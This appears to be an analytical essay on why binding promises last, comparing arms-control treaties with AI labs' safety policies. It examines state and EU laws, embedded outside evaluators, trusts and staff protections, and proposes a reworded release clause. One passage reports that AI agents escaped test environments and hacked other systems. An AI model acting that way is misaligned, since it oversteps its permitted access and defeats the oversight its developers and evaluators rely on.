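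Scharre has argued that the success of past bans depended mainly on how horrible a weapon seemed, how useful it was, and how many countries had to cooperate. The last two factors make autonomous weapons harder to ban, because they are useful and many countries can build drones. Opinion is divided on how horrible these weapons are.

Autonomy is also hard to verify from outside because it depends on software. Two otherwise identical drones can differ only in a setting that determines whether an operator must approve each target. An inspector who reads the code cannot be sure it will be the same days later, because an update takes minutes. Video of a strike does not show whether anyone approved the target. The weapon's own records might, but the government that fired it keeps them and could alter them.

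With so little chance of detection, p might be 0.1. In the earlier example, even a gain of 30 would then require a penalty of 300. Governments could instead base a rule on what a weapon can do, as the Geneva definition does, which is somewhat easier to inspect. But few governments would accept such a ban, because it would cover air defences such as the Phalanx. Rules about effects may be easier to check. If governments adopted the Red Cross's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people, bodies far from any military equipment would at least be a reason to investigate.

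In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer, a German researcher who belongs to a group that co-founded the Stop Killer Robots campaign, argues that regulation is difficult but feasible. He favours a legal duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. This duty avoids having to decide which machines are "killer robots", a category that hardly exists when almost any weapon can become autonomous. Verification would remain a problem, because outsiders would still have to find out what the operator did.

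The objection that too few states support a ban has weakened. In 2020 only about 30 did, and political scientists often estimate that a new international norm needs the support of about a third of all states before it spreads on its own. By 2026 some 130 states favoured a binding instrument, enough to start a treaty outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), as happened with landmines. But under the same theory, some supporters must also be influential on the issue, and the United States, Russia and Israel remain opposed. The landmine treaty suggests that members can keep such a promise for years without the great powers, until one of those powers threatens them.

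### Candidate causes of durability

Three cases can't settle what makes a promise last, and each explanation has evidence against it.

| Candidate cause | Case that supports it | Case that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the promise gains little | Lasers: armed forces had other weapons | Landmines: Finland gave up mines that it valued |
| The rule is cheap to obey | Submarines: obeying meant letting cargo through | Landmines: obeying was cheap for years, until the threat changed |
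| The text is binding and precise | Lasers: the ban defines even blindness | Submarines: the text was just as strict |
| Others can see a breach | Landmines: five states left openly instead of cheating | Submarines: everyone saw the sinkings |
| The weapon horrifies people | Lasers: blindness is easy to imagine | Submarines: Americans had gone to war over the practice |
| Likely enemies are bound too | Landmines: Russia never joined | Submarines: Japan had accepted the same rules |
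| There is no lawful exit | Landmines: five states used theirs | Submarines: the United States broke a rule without a time limit |

The best-supported explanation is the size of the gain from breaking a promise. It fits all three outcomes, and it also fits the promise of human control over nuclear weapons, which governments give up almost nothing to keep. Finland was an exception until 2025. AI labs are in a worse position than any of these governments because their gain from breaking a promise rises whenever a competitor catches up, and because they can usually withdraw from one by rewriting their own policies.

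## What would make a lab's safety policy harder to loosen

A lab can escape its safety policy by rewriting it, so the most useful tools make rewriting slower, more public or dependent on someone else's consent. American states have mostly chosen to make it more public.

### Laws that hold a lab to its own policy

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes a lab's published safety policy legally binding. Its main rules apply to developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a policy on catastrophic risks, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The policy must address ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the risks of using models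 inside the company, but the lab decides what to promise on each.

If the lab materially changes its safety policy, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what it cut and why, and keep the unredacted text for five years. It breaks the law if it makes a materially false statement about its compliance, unless it spoke in good faith and had reasonable grounds.

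These rules help prevent a lab from ignoring its own policy or quietly changing it, but they do little to stop a lab from loosening its policy openly. SB 53 was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic gave up its promise to pause by default. The law requires a lab to explain such a change, but not to get anyone's permission.

The 30-day period also creates a loophole. Suppose a lab weakens a safeguard on May 1 and on May 9 releases a model that the old safeguard would have blocked. It could wait until May 31 to publish the change. A prosecutor might argue that the old policy binds the lab until it publishes the new one, but the text doesn't clearly settle this. Requiring labs to publish changes 30 days before they take effect would close the loophole.

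A bigger problem is that the law gives labs a reason to promise less. Anthropic once finished a round of promised tests three days late. Under SB 53, a similar delay could count as a violation, while a promise to test "at suitable intervals" would be almost impossible to violate. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. That is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company the main rules cover, so the fine probably won't change many decisions. A public finding that a lab broke its own safety policy might do it more harm.

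SB 53 does even less for pledges on military use, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government".

New York legislators loosened the RAISE Act before its effective date of January 1, 2027. The original act required a "safety and security protocol" that specified protections against critical harm. The amended act instead requires a framework describing how the developer handles catastrophic risk, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The changes give labs nearly the same rules in New York and California. The act could still become stricter because it lets a new state office write regulations, according to *New York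 Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026).

Illinois went further with SB 315, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as the first state law to require independent audits. Most of the law takes effect in January 2027, but the annual audits don't start until 2028, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Audits are the best legal tool against outpacing because an auditor could discover that a lab had skipped a test or had documented a safeguard without putting it in place.

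The Illinois audit, however, checks whether a lab follows its own policy, so a lab with a weak policy can pass easily. Even a strong policy may be hard to audit. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because labs don't make standardised claims that could be clearly falsified, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra's work at METR gives her an unusually good view of the problem. Her argument applies less to simple questions, such as whether the lab ran the tests it promised and who approved the release.

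### Laws that set their own requirements

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A lab that deletes a safeguard from its policy still has these duties. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

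The Commission has barely used these powers. Bloomberg reported on December 4, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the act would be weakest before release, when a lab may be using its most capable models internally.

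Congress is considering three major AI proposals and has passed none. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a lab releases an advanced model, which would stop the lab from loosening a safety threshold at the last minute to release it. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

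Approval by a regulator is the strongest of these tools, but it carries the most risk if the regulator is slow, badly informed or under political pressure. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 gives labs some reason to worry about political pressure.

### What outside evaluators can see and publish

In September 2026, Anthropic promised stronger outside assessment. On October 15, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment, desks and internal tools.

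Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had made a similar promise on September 12. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Three of the arrangements at the two companies show how much the terms vary.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
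| Access | "Employee-like" | Selected models, data and staff | A handful of models and selected evaluations |
| What the company may redact | Some confidential information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Extra limit on publishing | No company veto | Needs OpenAI's attestation, or independent proof, to use what staff say | Nothing about internal-only models |
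| May disclose that redactions mattered | Yes | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. Transluce must submit its staff for approval, and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, although Transluce will report which ones OpenAI declines. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the access is not comparable to an employee's.

Altman's promise therefore loosened within about nine weeks. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting a different pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and did not mention Altman's. Under the accord, companies promised only to work with independent evaluators. Mowshowitz still welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it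 won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Giving reviewers better access doesn't always lead to a better public report. METR's terms for an earlier review let Anthropic veto the whole document, but Anthropic made no redactions (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Under the newer terms, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did so to remove information that could speed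 up other developers. The most likely reason for the difference is that the earlier reviewers had worked only from Anthropic's own report and so had few secrets to reveal.

Readers of that assessment can see METR's conclusions and a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, but they have little means of checking its reasoning. Because they have to trust METR, its independence matters. METR takes no money from AI companies, though it uses a significant amount of free computing credit from them.

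Evaluators are most useful against reinterpretation, since they can compare a lab's reading of a threshold with evidence that outsiders lack. METR published its doubts about Anthropic's view that its models were below the research threshold. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that the threshold had been met. The timing doesn't prove that METR's review influenced that statement, but it would have been awkward for Anthropic to keep denying for long that it had met the threshold. None of the evaluators can stop a lab from amending its policy, though, and a lab can decline to renew an evaluation arrangement it dislikes.

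### Boards, trusts and staff who object

Someone inside the company can have a power that outside evaluators lack, which is the power to refuse. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) reports that, under the arrangement in the company's filing to go public, a single share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The seven co-founders hold that share through a company they own. Public shareholders will therefore have little power to demand a looser safety policy.

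The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended. Even the strictest clause in a safety policy can be weakened by changing the rule for replacing the people who guard it. Anthropic's board must consult the trustees on changes to the policy, but can proceed despite their objections. The trustees could later elect different directors, though the model in question might be in use by then. A right to refuse any loosening would be stronger, but it would also make the trustees responsible for decisions about models that they may not understand as well as the staff do.

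Transluce will give its full findings, including whatever OpenAI cuts from the public version, to the Safety and Security Committee on the board of OpenAI's foundation. This is a sensible way to handle secrets, provided the committee acts on what it reads.

Staff are usually the first to notice when a lab's practice departs from its policy. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to the company, an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the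 problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't easily judge between these accounts, because much of the evidence is presumably information OpenAI considers sensitive. A company can have good reason to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, including a safety researcher. But even if OpenAI is right on every point, its remaining employees may now avoid evaluators unless they know exactly what they're allowed to discuss. The rules OpenAI announced five weeks later only partly help. Apollo's team can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and must involve the company before any substantive conversation with other employees who approach them.

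SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees who report catastrophic risks and requires labs to offer an anonymous reporting channel. From 2027, California's attorney general will publish anonymised summaries of the reports. Illinois adds stronger duties on internal reporting, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). These protections cover people who take a concern to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. They may not cover an employee who explains a problem to an evaluator, which is what the dispute at OpenAI was reportedly about. A lab could fill this gap by publishing a list of subjects that staff may always discuss with its evaluators.

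### Rewriting a weak clause

A lab can also restrict its own power to amend. Suppose its policy contains this sentence:

> We aim to have appropriate safeguards in place before releasing a model with dangerous hacking abilities.

Almost any release would comply. The lab could improve the sentence in six steps.

| Step | New wording | Loophole it closes | Cost to the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "We will not release" the model until "every safeguard in Annex A is running" | Managers can call whatever is ready "appropriate" | One late safeguard holds up the release |
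| 2 | The rule applies if the model "breaks into our test network in any of 20 attempts" | Managers can see the results and then decide that the ability isn't dangerous | The test may catch a harmless model, and needs updating |
| 3 | "Release, or use outside a sealed test environment" | Staff can use the unprotected model for months before release | Researchers lose their best tool while engineers finish the safeguards |
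| 4 | "An outside evaluator runs the test and may publish the result" | The lab can test its own model half-heartedly | Testing takes longer, and secrets may leak |
| 5 | A weaker version takes effect "90 days after we publish it with reasons", and not for any model already tested | The lab can edit the rule just before a release | A mistaken rule stays in force for three months, and longer for the model in hand |
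| 6 | "The trust may waive the wait to correct an error, if it first publishes its reasons" | None. This step reduces the cost of step 5 | Managers must persuade people they don't employ |

The number of attempts in step 2 strongly affects whether the test catches a dangerous model. If a model can break into the network 10% of the time, it has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts, but only a 41% chance in five. If the clause left the number open, the lab could run five attempts and miss the model more often than not, without cheating on any single test.

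After all six steps, the clause reads:

> If a model breaks into our test network in any of 20 attempts, we will not release it or use it outside a sealed test environment until every safeguard in Annex A is running. An outside evaluator runs the test and may publish the result. Any change that weakens this clause, the annex or the test takes effect 90 days after we publish it with our reasons, and does not apply to models already tested. The trust may waive the 90-day wait to correct an error if it first publishes its reasons.

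The final version mentions the annex and the test because otherwise the lab could leave the clause alone and delete a safeguard from the list. It still has gaps. Someone must decide whether a change "weakens" the clause, and the lab would prefer to decide this itself. The trust or the evaluator could decide instead, and treat doubtful cases as weakening. The lab could also come to interpret "sealed" as allowing a few useful connections to the internet. It could keep a public log of how it interprets the policy, alongside its record of every version, so that readers can see reinterpretations as well as edits.

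Step 3 probably requires a lab to give up the most, since it may gain more from using a strong model in its own research than from selling it a month earlier. Labs may also resist this step the most.

A 90-day wait before policy changes take effect would have affected two revisions, OpenAI's just before it released o3 and Anthropic's just before it released Claude Opus 4. Both companies could still have made the changes, but they would have had to meet the old rules or delay the releases.

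### The case against rigid rules

The first frontier safety policies contained some poor guesses, such as Anthropic's early rule on models that can copy themselves. If the company had needed a regulator's permission to drop that rule, it might have spent months defending against a minor danger while neglecting a worse one. A lab that expects its promises to be permanent may also make fewer of them. Anthropic might never have promised to pause if it had thought it could not take the promise back.

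A waiting period before a policy can be loosened largely answers the worry about early mistakes, because labs can still correct them after the delay. Labs can also let stricter rules take effect at once. The chance that a lab will promise less to begin with is harder to deal with. A law could set a minimum for every policy, but legislators would then have to make the early guesses about which rules are needed.

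Competition is the stronger objection. The leading American labs are so close in capability that a careful lab could lose most of its lead in a single 90-day wait while a rival with a vaguer policy carried on. If the rival is also more reckless, the wait could make everyone less safe. This is a good reason to put the waiting period in a law that applies to every large lab, though a state law can only partly achieve that. For example, IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains that the RAISE Act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. That would reach most American competitors, but perhaps not a Chinese lab that has no business there.

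Until such a law exists, a lab could adopt a shorter wait on its own. Even 30 days' notice would have ruled out the two last-minute edits, and it should seldom seriously hinder a lab that plans its releases months ahead.

### Hard to change and hard to change unnoticed

Publishing a dated list of changes to a policy takes very little effort and makes the policy hard to change unnoticed. Such a list would have shown that OpenAI had dropped the ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, a change that a journalist discovered.

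Public notice doesn't by itself make a policy hard to change, however. Anthropic explained its February 2026 revision at length and critics read it closely, but the revision still removed the promise to pause. Publicity deters a lab only if somebody who reads the new text can respond in a way that hurts the lab, perhaps by leaving the company, cancelling a contract or passing a law. Much of the public criticism of labs comes from people who can't do any of these things.

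Consent rules can make a safeguard hard to weaken even when the public never learns of an attempt, because a trust can refuse the request. But if the trust agrees in secret, outsiders can't object, so step 6 requires it to publish its reasons first.

For most thresholds, notice and a short wait before a change are probably enough, because labs will have to keep correcting them as they learn more. Outside consent makes more sense for a few rules that seldom need correcting, such as who runs the tests, who may publish the results, and how the lab may amend its policy. Labs mostly protect the wrong rules, revising their thresholds in public and in great detail but setting evaluators' terms in private contracts that they can let expire.
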